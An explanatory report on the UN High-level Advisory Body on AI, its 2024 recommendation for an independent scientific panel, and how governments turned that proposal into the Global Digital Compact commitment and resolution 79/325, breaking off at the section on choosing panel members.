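# The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI and its call for a scientific panel

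## How Guterres came to convene the Advisory Body, and who sat on it

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 people, to advise on the rules and institutions through which countries might govern AI together. The Advisory Body worked for about a year and wrote two reports. The final one, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), makes seven recommendations, the first of which is to create an independent scientific panel to assess what AI can do and what risks it carries. Three days after the report came out, UN member states committed in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, to creating such a panel. The General Assembly established it in August 2025.

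### Two models: the IPCC and the IAEA

Much of the debate about what the UN should build for AI drew on two older institutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a shared account of climate science. Its member governments commission each report and agree on the outline. Scientists then assess published research, since the IPCC runs no studies of its own. Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The procedure is slow, but a government cannot easily disown a text its own delegates approved. The IPCC has no power to check what any country does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, can check whether countries comply with their nuclear agreements. According to the final report, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the agency, which enforces them through inspections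 and monitoring, backed by the threat of Security Council action. In return, states get help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

Calls for an "IPCC for AI" began before the Advisory Body reported. On 7 June 2018, shortly before a summit of the G7 group of large advanced economies, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada and President Emmanuel Macron of France announced a plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Trudeau described it as a future "global point of reference" for sharing AI research results. The panel's mandate followed at a G7 conference that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019). Chivot attacked the plan the same week in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI" Will Only Set Back...*. By November 2019 the plan had become the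 Global Partnership on AI, which Science|Business described as a possible prototype for global cooperation in *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). The idea of an IPCC for AI returned after the release of ChatGPT. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for such a body in September 2023, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same call in October.

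### From the 2020 Roadmap to the Security Council

Guterres had proposed an advisory body on AI three years before he convened one, in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. He issued the Roadmap on 11 June 2020 in response to an earlier expert panel on digital cooperation. It gives three reasons for his proposal: developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums on AI, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to bring them together, and governments needed more expertise of their own. In a footnote, Guterres described the Global Partnership on AI as led by a coalition of "mainly like-minded" states, so the French-Canadian plan had not resolved his concern about the absence of developing countries.

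The body Guterres had in mind in 2020 differed from the one he eventually convened. It was to be a standing forum where institutions would exchange views on standards and good practice, and its members were to be member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. In June 2022 Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador for disarmament, as his Envoy on Technology, and ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, listed the advisory body among the projects the envoy's office was coordinating. In a 2023 policy brief on the planned Global Digital Compact, Guterres promised to start work on the body by the end of the year, as Macau Business reported in *UN chief proposes Global Digital Compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies*. By then he wanted it to set out options for governing AI internationally, possibly including an "AI Accord".

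Guterres's views on AI drew wider attention at a press conference on 12 June 2023. He was there to present a paper on disinformation but began with AI, telling reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening" and loudest from the developers who designed it (Guterres, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). He then said he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, an idea that had come partly from the industry. A month earlier, OpenAI had suggested that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power, according to Creamer Media's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023). Guterres said the model appealed to him because the IAEA is "a very solid, knowledge-based institution"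 and also has some regulatory functions, "even if limited" (VOA, *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*).

Guterres said that "only member States can create" such an agency, "not the Secretariat of the United Nations", Creamer Media reported. He could create an advisory body himself, and he announced his intention to do so at the same press conference, as China Daily reported in *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He was also less committed to hard regulation than the headlines about a watchdog suggested. He said that in such a fast-moving industry, norms set one day can be out of date the next, and VOA reported that he preferred a constant process that would produce "soft law", meaning non-binding norms and codes of conduct.

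On 18 July 2023, Guterres addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI, which the United Kingdom had called. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed "calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity, and named as possible models the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) "or" the IPCC. These bodies do very different jobs. The IAEA carries out inspections, the IPCC assesses research, and government and industry experts write aviation safety and security standards through ICAO, which national authorities then apply. Guterres did not choose among the three, although people sometimes cite the speech as a call for an IAEA for AI or an IPCC for AI. However, one of the tasks he gave the new entity was to "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance, which goes well beyond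 what the IPCC does.

The same speech contained reasons to doubt that the nuclear model would transfer to AI. Guterres told the Council that powerful AI models were already widely available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Each of these points makes it harder for an inspectorate to find what it needs to inspect and a government to answer for it. As "a first step", Guterres announced an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

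That wording can lead readers to confuse the Advisory Body with the Scientific Advisory Board, which Guterres set up the same summer. The UN announced the board in August 2023 to advise him and his senior managers on science in general. It consists of seven scholars, the chief scientists of UN agencies, the Envoy on Technology and the rector of the United Nations University, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. The United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board* lists Thuli Madonsela, a law professor, and Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate in physiology, among the scholars. The "scientific advisory body" in press reports of the June press conference is this board. The two groups had separate tasks, though Gill sat on both and the Advisory Body consulted the board in January 2024.

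### Mandate, selection and money

The UN opened a public call for candidates in August 2023. According to the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, anyone could nominate an expert, including themselves, until the end of that month. Member states could also put forward names, and Guterres made the final choice. *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives a total of over 2,000 nominations, while a UN slide deck, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Some people may have received more than one nomination. On either count, about one candidate in fifty got a seat.

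The terms of reference, reprinted in the United Nations' final report, provided for 38 members and a member-secretary, who was Gill. The members were to deliver a high-level analysis of options for governing AI internationally by 31 December 2023, and a second report by 31 August 2024. The second report "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency. The mandate thus allowed for the agency Guterres had raised as an idea in June 2023, but the members eventually declined to recommend one for the time being. The interim report appeared on 21 December 2023 and the final report on 19 September 2024, just before the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York.

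Other clauses required the members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". A small secretariat in Gill's office supported them, and the money came from "extrabudgetary donor resources", meaning voluntary contributions outside the UN's regular budget. Governments were free to ignore the Advisory Body's advice.

Guterres spoke more calmly about AI when he launched the group than he had in June. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he set aside "a host of doomsday scenarios" and focused on development, inequality and the misuse of AI against democracy. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023) listed "building a global scientific consensus on risks and challenges" among the immediate tasks. The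 group's 39 part-time advisers could hardly do that in a year, and they later proposed giving a similar job to a permanent panel.

### The members

The table sorts the members by their main post in October 2023, as given in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). A few would fit in more than one row.

| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| Government, parliament or court (9) | Omar Sultan Al Olama (AI minister, United Arab Emirates); Latifa Al-Abdulkarim (Shura Council, Saudi Arabia); Estela Aranha (adviser to Brazil's justice minister); Carme Artigas (state secretary for digitalisation and AI, Spain); Anna Christmann (aerospace coordinator, Germany); He Ruimin (chief AI officer, Singapore); Haksoo Ko (chair of the data protection commission, South Korea); Philip Thigo (government adviser, Kenya); Jimena Sofia Viveros Álvarez (chief of staff to a Supreme Court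 justice, Mexico) |
| Technology company (5) | Natasha Crampton (Microsoft); Hiroaki Kitano (Sony); James Manyika (Google-Alphabet); Mira Murati (OpenAI); Nazneen Rajani (Hugging Face) |
| University or research institute (15) | Anna Abramova (MGIMO, Moscow); Paolo Benanti (Pontifical Gregorian University); Virginia Dignum (Umeå); Arisa Ema (Tokyo); Wendy Hall (Southampton); Andreas Krause (ETH Zurich); Maria Vanina Martinez Posse (IIIA-CSIC, Spain); Petri Myllymäki (Helsinki); Seydina Moussa Ndiaye (Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University, Senegal); Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study); Craig Ramlal (West Indies); Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem (Pretoria); Marietje Schaake (Stanford); Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang Linghan (China University of Political Science and Law) |
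| Campaign group, foundation or other non-profit (6) | Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation); Nighat Dad (Digital Rights Foundation, Pakistan); Vilas Dhar (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation); Mohamed Farahat (North Africa Internet Governance Forum); Sharad Sharma (iSPIRT Foundation, India); Jaan Tallinn (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) |
| Other (4) | Ran Balicer (Clalit Health Services, Israel); Ian Bremmer (Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy); Amandeep Singh Gill (UN Envoy on Technology); Rahaf Harfoush (digital anthropologist) |

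The co-chairs were Artigas, then a serving government official, and Manyika, a senior Google executive. Bremmer and Schaake were co-rapporteurs, with particular responsibility for the reports. Some members' posts changed during the year. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Artigas as a former state secretary and Rajani as the head of Collinear AI.

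The UN counted 33 countries among the members, but it counted by nationality, which makes the members from technology companies look more geographically diverse than their employers were. Four of the five worked for American firms, and the UN listed none of those four under the United States. It listed Manyika under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania, Crampton under New Zealand and Rajani under India. The three members listed as American were Bremmer, Dhar and Nelson.

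A Reuters story on the launch, which ran as Gulf Business' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023), named the executives from Sony, OpenAI and Microsoft. The UN said all members served in a personal capacity, and the members added in the final report that its language implied no endorsement by their organisations. This rule frees employers from any commitment to the text but does less to address conflicts of interest, since an executive who speaks personally still works for a company that new rules might bind, and a serving minister is in a similar position. A member's company post also did not determine what they would argue. When the final report came out, Rajani wrote an article for *Fortune* under a headline about "Big Tech and rich nations" hijacking AI development. The United Nations slides list it among the members' opinion pieces.

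### A year of meetings

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after the launch. They held plenary meetings in person in New York in December, Geneva in March 2024 and Singapore in late May. They also held more than a hundred virtual discussions, according to their final report. They completed the interim report in less than two months, then spent about five months on consultation and less than three months drafting the final report.

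The Advisory Body consulted widely for a body with a small secretariat. It did so mainly through 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects such as education, children, faith, open-source software and the future of work, with more than 500 participants. The annex to the report lists 19 sessions, including three on peace and security and two each on agriculture and standards. Over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent more than 250 written submissions. Members or UN staff also took part in more than 40 consultations and briefings, including visits to China and Silicon Valley, a meeting at Moscow's MGIMO and a presentation to the US government's National AI Advisory Committee.

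Gill's office also ran a survey on AI risks in May 2024, with 348 respondents from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's "Western European and Others" group, which includes the United States, and 57% lived in those countries. The office first invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, then tried to reach under-represented regions. The survey is useful as a record of the views of experts the UN could reach, but it does not measure expert opinion worldwide.

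In the final report, the members claimed only "a majority consensus". No member had to endorse every point, and they affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). Not requiring unanimity probably helped a group that included a Microsoft executive, a Russian academic and a Pakistani digital rights campaigner finish on time. But the statement does not identify the dissenters or the points in dispute, so it does not show whether all 39 members supported the scientific panel.

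## The Advisory Body's case for a UN scientific panel

Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI first outlined a scientific assessment body in their *Interim Report* (2023). They wrote that "a new organizational structure" should take on new coordination and supervisory functions, but they did not yet propose a single model for governing AI. Instead, they listed seven "institutional functions" needed for countries to govern AI together and ranked them by "hardness", from regular assessment of where AI is heading (the softest) to compliance (the hardest). On compliance, they wrote that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms.

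Under the first function, independent experts would report to policymakers "in a manner similar to the IPCC", but much more often, "say every six months". They would have "arrangements with companies on access to information" for research and for horizon-scanning, the search for emerging risks. A table in the interim report split the work into three tasks. One, labelled "scientific assessment", was in fact a review of the world's AI policies, and another was a report on risks that cross borders. In the third, experts would grade existing and upcoming AI models on a risk scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. This task was closer to a regulator's job than to the IPCC's, and it would have required companies to cooperate before they released a model. The members dropped the grading task from the final report.

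### Kaye's criticisms, and how far the final report met them

In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, David Kaye (2024), a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, welcomed the attention to countries outside the centres of AI development but found the remedies vague. The interim report's diagnosis was that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI while the harms fall unevenly. Kaye asked why, if concentrated power is the problem, the solution is "interoperability", meaning rules that fit together across borders. Similar rules everywhere are convenient for multinational companies, but a country with its own approach to data protection may have good reasons to keep it. Kaye was also puzzled that the Advisory Body's members had not considered competition law.

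His other main complaint was about human rights. The members had made international law one of their guiding principles but had not mentioned the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which had already done significant work on AI. They had also not cited the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out the duties of states and the responsibilities of companies when business causes harm.

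The final report partly addressed the complaint about human rights. The members cited the Guiding Principles, named OHCHR as a source of staff for a new UN office on AI and gave OHCHR a part in work on standards. They also wrote that human rights law would be "a compass for defining pertinent risks" in the scientific panel's work. However, Kaye had asked for OHCHR to have a central role, and the members' examples of agencies to support the panel were ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

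The Advisory Body did less about concentrated power. In its final report, it left competition policy to national and regional authorities and suggested it as a possible workshop topic. It proposed helping poorer countries get computing power, data and training, which it said would also help with the "disproportionate power" of a handful of companies. It estimated the cost at $350 million to $1 billion a year, which it noted was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. This spending could help researchers in countries that have almost no computing power, but it seems unlikely to reduce the power of the largest developers. Critics have since made a similar complaint about the UN Panel, for example in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*.

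The members did add a reason for interoperability that Kaye had found missing. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, had told them that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

### The argument for a panel at the UN

The Advisory Body argued in its final report that AI changes so quickly and produces so much information that outsiders struggle to tell hype from reality. It said this confusion favours the major AI companies over policymakers, civil society and the public. It added that scientists in different countries collaborate too little, which leads to misperceptions and mistrust between governments. It proposed a panel because states need "timely, impartial and reliable scientific knowledge" from a source other than the companies.

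The Advisory Body's members called shared knowledge about AI a "global public good", something everyone can use once it exists. An assessment of AI risks costs about the same to write whether one government reads it or 193 do, so it makes sense for countries to pay for one together instead of duplicating each other's work.

Finally, the members argued that the UN should host the work because it includes every country. They conceded that the UN is "far from perfect" but thought its membership and its basis in international law gave it a legitimacy that smaller groups lack. They also argued that if rules covered only some countries, the others might compete by lowering their standards, and that a government is more likely to trust findings its own scientists helped to produce.

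The argument from unequal knowledge shows a problem, but a panel can solve it only if the panel can learn things that companies have not published. The efficiency argument supports some kind of international assessment, but the United Kingdom had already commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The interim version was available before the Advisory Body finished its work, and the members recommended building on it. The case for a new UN panel therefore depends heavily on the inclusion argument, and the members' best-known evidence for that argument was a count of countries.

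### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The members checked which countries had joined each of a sample of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, 68 had joined between one and six, and 118 had joined none.

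| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The figure of seven results largely from which texts were sampled. The seven countries are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). One of the texts was a statement by G7 ministers, so practically no other country could have scored seven out of seven.

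The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on what the members left out. They excluded regional initiatives and did not count a country as involved just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. They also excluded the UN's own texts, namely UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted the first resolution unanimously, so including it would have reduced the number of countries involved in no initiative to about zero.

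The members disclosed this exclusion in a footnote and labelled the chart "non-United Nations", which is reasonable if the aim is to show what the UN could add. Some press coverage left out the label. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) put the seven countries in "the seven major initiatives linked to AI", which implies there were no others. In its press release, the United Nations said that "no global framework exists to govern AI", without mentioning UNESCO's recommendation in the same passage.

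Some of the seven initiatives are open to countries that did not help start them. The members replied that these initiatives might not bring in enough countries soon enough, and that a few countries and companies would still make the decisions. This is a fair point, because a country that signs a text written by others has little influence over it.

A bigger problem is that the count measures who takes part in making rules, while the proposed panel would assess science. The members wrote that national and regional efforts to build a shared scientific understanding of AI also have gaps in representation, which can affect how assessments are scoped, funded and carried out, but they gave no figures for this. The count is good evidence for the UN forum they also proposed, where governments would discuss AI policy, but only indirect evidence for a scientific panel.

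### The Risk Global Pulse Check

The members' other evidence for inclusion came from the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a survey that Gill's office ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The 348 respondents, from the UN's wider networks, rated how worried they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They then rated 14 kinds of harm separately. Just over a third reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. The United Nations did not publish the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate.

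About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned overall. Most also expected AI to speed up, with 74% predicting faster technical change and 89% faster adoption. The kinds of harm that worried them most were:

- damage to the information environment, such as disinformation (78% concerned or very concerned)
- states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%)
- inequality from concentrated control of AI (74%)
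- malicious use by non-state groups such as criminals or terrorists (72%)

Fewer than half were as worried about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, including a loss of human control. This may help explain why the final report gives more space to misuse and inequality than to loss of control, although the members had other reasons to focus on development.

The members concluded that an unrepresentative group could overlook the concerns of much of humanity, because survey responses differed between regions and between men and women. The survey modestly supports this conclusion. Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about 12 of the 14 harms, but the largest gap was only 0.35 points, for inaccurate AI output in critical fields such as medicine. Both groups ranked the same four harms highest, though in a different order. African respondents were the most worried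 overall and those from Asia and the Pacific the least, so there was no simple divide between North and South. The gaps between women and men were larger, reaching 0.63 points for human rights violations. This suggests that the balance of men and women on a panel could matter at least as much as the balance of regions. However, the sample cannot settle the question, because people in the same professional networks may think alike wherever they live.

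### Recommendation 1

The members recommended an independent international scientific panel of experts from many disciplines, serving as unpaid volunteers and in a personal capacity. It would have three tasks:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agree and where more research is needed
- quarterly digests of research on ways AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, especially in neglected areas
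- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks or significant gaps in governance

The panel would mainly collect, condense and explain other people's work for three audiences, and would "not necessarily conduct its own research". For scientists, it could encourage more research in public institutions, since the cost of computing power had helped push basic AI research into private companies. Governments would get regular independent assessments, and the annual survey of risks would help set the agenda for the UN's policy discussions. The public would get an impartial source of information.

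The United Nations' final report also contains a fairly detailed plan for setting up the panel. The panel would start with 30 to 50 members. Governments could nominate candidates, and experts could nominate themselves, as they had for the Advisory Body. The membership would have to be diverse in region, gender and discipline, and could rotate. The panel would meet mostly online, with perhaps two in-person plenary meetings a year, and could bring extra experts into working groups. A steering committee would set the research agenda, oversee resource allocation and review the panel's output. The first term would last three to five years, after which the Secretary-General would review whether to extend it.

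The members named the IPCC and three other precedents: the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity (IPBES) and the scientific committee on Antarctic research. They wrote that none was "perfectly suited to assessing AI technology" and that the UN should not copy any of them directly. They said little about why, though in the interim report they had pointed to the range of people with a stake in AI and the variety of its uses. Speed is another obvious reason. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle three, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts. A yearly report on AI would be more up to date but less thoroughly reviewed.

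The workload looks heavy for volunteers, since the annual report and quarterly digests alone come to five publications a year. Elsewhere in the final report, the Advisory Body wanted the panel to coordinate work on what counts as "open" AI, send representatives to a body on standards and possibly advise a new fund. Some of this goes beyond summarising science. A report on "gaps in the governance landscape", for instance, requires a view of what good governance would look like.

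### What the proposal left open

The most important omission from Recommendation 1 is the interim report's arrangements for access to company information. The members instead wrote about "information-sharing between AI companies and the broader AI community" and about the UN as a "safe harbour" where researchers could exchange ideas. Neither would oblige a company to disclose anything. A panel that relied on published research would know little about unreleased models or unpublished safety tests, where the gap in knowledge between companies and governments is likely to be widest.

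The members also did not settle whether governments would approve the panel's text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. They wrote that the panel would be independent, "particularly in relation to its findings and conclusions", which suggests they did not want line-by-line approval, but they did not rule it out. The question was still open eight months later, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

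The members also left open several smaller questions that affect how independent such a panel could be. They did not specify who would sit on the steering committee, which would have considerable influence over the results through its control of the research agenda. They named no funding source and set no rules on conflicts of interest. Both issues came up again once the UN Panel existed, as in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The members wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses of AI, but did not say whether the panel should too.

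### The other six recommendations

The panel was one part of a larger package. The remaining recommendations, with their original numbers, were:

2. A policy dialogue, twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, where governments and others would compare approaches, voluntarily report serious AI incidents and discuss the panel's findings.
3. An AI standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, evaluate them and identify gaps.
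4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, offering training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. A global fund for AI, which would collect money and contributions in kind to help countries that cannot afford these resources.
6. A global AI data framework, with shared definitions, standards on the origin and use of training data, and model agreements for sharing it.
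7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General and supporting the other bodies.

### Why the members did not recommend an agency

None of the seven proposals would give the UN power to inspect or punish anyone. The Star reported that the experts "held back" from proposing a strong worldwide governing body, even though their mandate allowed them to recommend a new agency and some people they consulted had asked for one with "muscle and teeth".

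The members gave two main reasons for not recommending an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Their consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for one, and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The second reason is political and doesn't bear on whether such an agency would be useful. The members were open about this, and wrote that they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Feedback on the interim report also pointed to a legal obstacle, since states would have to agree on treaty obligations before an agency could enforce them.

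They also doubted that the IAEA model would fit. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the infrastructure. AI is a loose term for many technologies, and both companies and states hold its most powerful capabilities. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members did not expect AI weapons to be either expensive or hard to hide. They found aviation an imperfect match too, because regulators can easily separate civilian aircraft from military ones. They thought some bodies that police the financial system without a treaty might offer inspiration.

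Still, they did not reject an agency for good. If the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", they wrote, states might need a stronger institution. They listed three developments that could justify one:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", a term they left undefined and a quality they said the systems of 2024 did not have

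An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI.

These thresholds are too vague to trigger action on their own. The members did not specify what evidence would count as a "prospect" of uncontrollable AI, and any decision to act would remain with governments. They also warned that if the world waits for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late". Yet one of their examples of how such controls can develop was chemical weapons regulation, which took from 1899 to 1993 to produce the Chemical Weapons Convention.

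In the meantime, the Advisory Body proposed a "watching brief", with experts looking out for emerging issues. The scientific panel could commission research on whether the world needs an AI agency and publish it in the quarterly digests. The digests are an odd place for this research, since Recommendation 1 reserves them for ways AI could help with development and leaves risks to the annual and ad hoc reports.

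## What governments agreed to and what they built

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future (General Assembly resolution 79/1). They committed to establish, within the United Nations, a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". They also committed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and "all relevant stakeholders" would meet alongside existing UN conferences. The Compact is a political agreement, not a treaty. The leaders left most of the panel's design, including its size and who would choose its members, to later talks.

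The draft Compact had included the proposed panel since 1 April, so the commitment cannot have come from the Advisory Body's final report, which was published only three days before the Compact was adopted.

### How the panel got into the Compact

In his 2023 UN policy brief, Guterres asked member states for an advisory body on AI and a joint research effort with industry, but not for a scientific panel. The panel also seems to have been absent from the talks in early 2024. The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations as co-facilitators, and in February they circulated a list of possible elements for the Compact. The summary in CADE's *Possible elements of the Global Digital Compact outlined by co-facilitators* includes a section on governing AI but does not mention a panel.

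Governments commented on the list on 29 February. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), China and the G77, a group of developing countries, wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, while Russia disputed that supranational bodies were urgently needed to regulate AI. Many others, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India, asked the co-facilitators to build on existing institutions or avoid duplicating them. The summary records no request for a scientific panel, but it covers only one day of statements and is not exhaustive.

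A month later, the co-facilitators included a panel in the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The table traces the commitment from that draft to *GDC Rev 3* (2024).

| Draft | Scientific panel | Policy forum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 (zero draft) | Reports every six months, early warning "as necessary", work on shared definitions and assessment methods | Annual dialogue of experts, including some from government AI safety institutes |
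| 15 May (Rev. 1) | Covers "AI and Emerging Technologies"; reports with no set frequency | International Contact Group of government experts, meeting once a year |
| 26 June (Rev. 2) | Covers AI only; annual reports; balanced geographic representation | Annual Global Dialogue of member states, informed by the panel's reports |
| 11 July (Rev. 3) | "Independent" panel "within the United Nations"; no mention of regular reports | Global Dialogue of governments and others, which "could be informed" by the panel's work |

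The zero draft closely resembles the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023. Both mention six-monthly reports and horizon-scanning. The May revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* also includes a commitment to "assess the future directions and implications of AI", which is almost word for word the name of the interim report's first institutional function. These shared details are harder to explain without the interim report than the general idea, which could have come from many places because people had been calling for an IPCC for AI since 2018.

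The proposal also had an easy route into the Compact. Gill's office both supported the Advisory Body and ran consultations on the Compact, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). Officials or the co-facilitators probably took the idea of a panel from the interim report, and governments probably then accepted it without having asked for it.

The Compact negotiations may also have influenced the Advisory Body. The May revision had dropped the six-monthly reporting interval without setting another. The June revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) called for annual reports, and in September the Advisory Body recommended an annual report too. Its members were still drafting in June and were consulting many of the governments negotiating the Compact, so it is unclear from the dates who changed their mind first.

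Most of the governments' changes made the commitment less specific. They dropped the early warnings and the work on definitions, and by July they had made the panel's link to the Dialogue optional. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) notes that they also replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding" in June. Understanding is an easier goal, since a panel can explain a disagreement without resolving it. Changing "under the auspices of the UN" to "within the United Nations" probably gave member states a stronger claim to decide the panel's membership and mandate.

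The co-facilitators put the July draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. Governments objected, but outsiders could not see what was in dispute until the next version leaked on 28 August. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), campaigners complained that the July draft was not public when earlier revisions had been. DNSRF listed AI among the contested subjects, but the panel stayed in the text. Alexander (2024), who shared the leaked version on a mailing list, noted that "the new AI panel and annual dialogue remain".

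### Negotiating the details

Costa Rica and Spain led the next round of talks, according to CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates the first consultation to 17 January 2025, the zero draft to March and the fourth revision to 17 July. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August.

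Negotiators disagreed about what the Dialogue should lead to. Under the June draft, the president of the General Assembly would have appointed co-facilitators to lead consultations on a further resolution on AI governance. In July they replaced this with talks on a declaration, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is weaker than either. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a 2027 review of the Compact.

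The negotiators also narrowed the panel's scope. The Compact already applied only to the "non-military domain", and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported that the June draft made this limit explicit for the resolution. That draft (United Nations, 2025) applied the limit only to the resolution itself, but the final version also applies it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The panel therefore cannot assess states' use of AI in armed conflict, which ranked second among the worries in the Advisory Body's risk survey. Governments did not define "non-military", so it is unclear how the panel should treat technology with both civilian and military uses, such as AI that finds security flaws in software.

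The main rules for the UN Panel are:

- **Membership:** 40 people serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.
- **Nomination:** the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, giving "due consideration" to candidates from member states. The General Assembly appoints them.
- **Conflicts of interest:** candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests in their nominations, and members must keep disclosing them.
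- **Leadership:** the members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
- **Reports:** the panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs if it sees a need. It presents the report at the Dialogue.
- **Contact with governments:** the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

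The rule on conflicts of interest is fairly weak. Governments did not say which interests should disqualify a candidate or require the UN to publish the disclosures. They did require voluntary contributions to the panel to be made public.

The resolution is clearer on whether governments would approve the panel's text, which the Advisory Body had left open. During the talks, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested an advisory council that would have to approve the annual report and could amend it by a two-thirds majority. Governments included no such step. They can give their views to the co-chairs, but the panel decides what to write.

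### Choosing the 40 members

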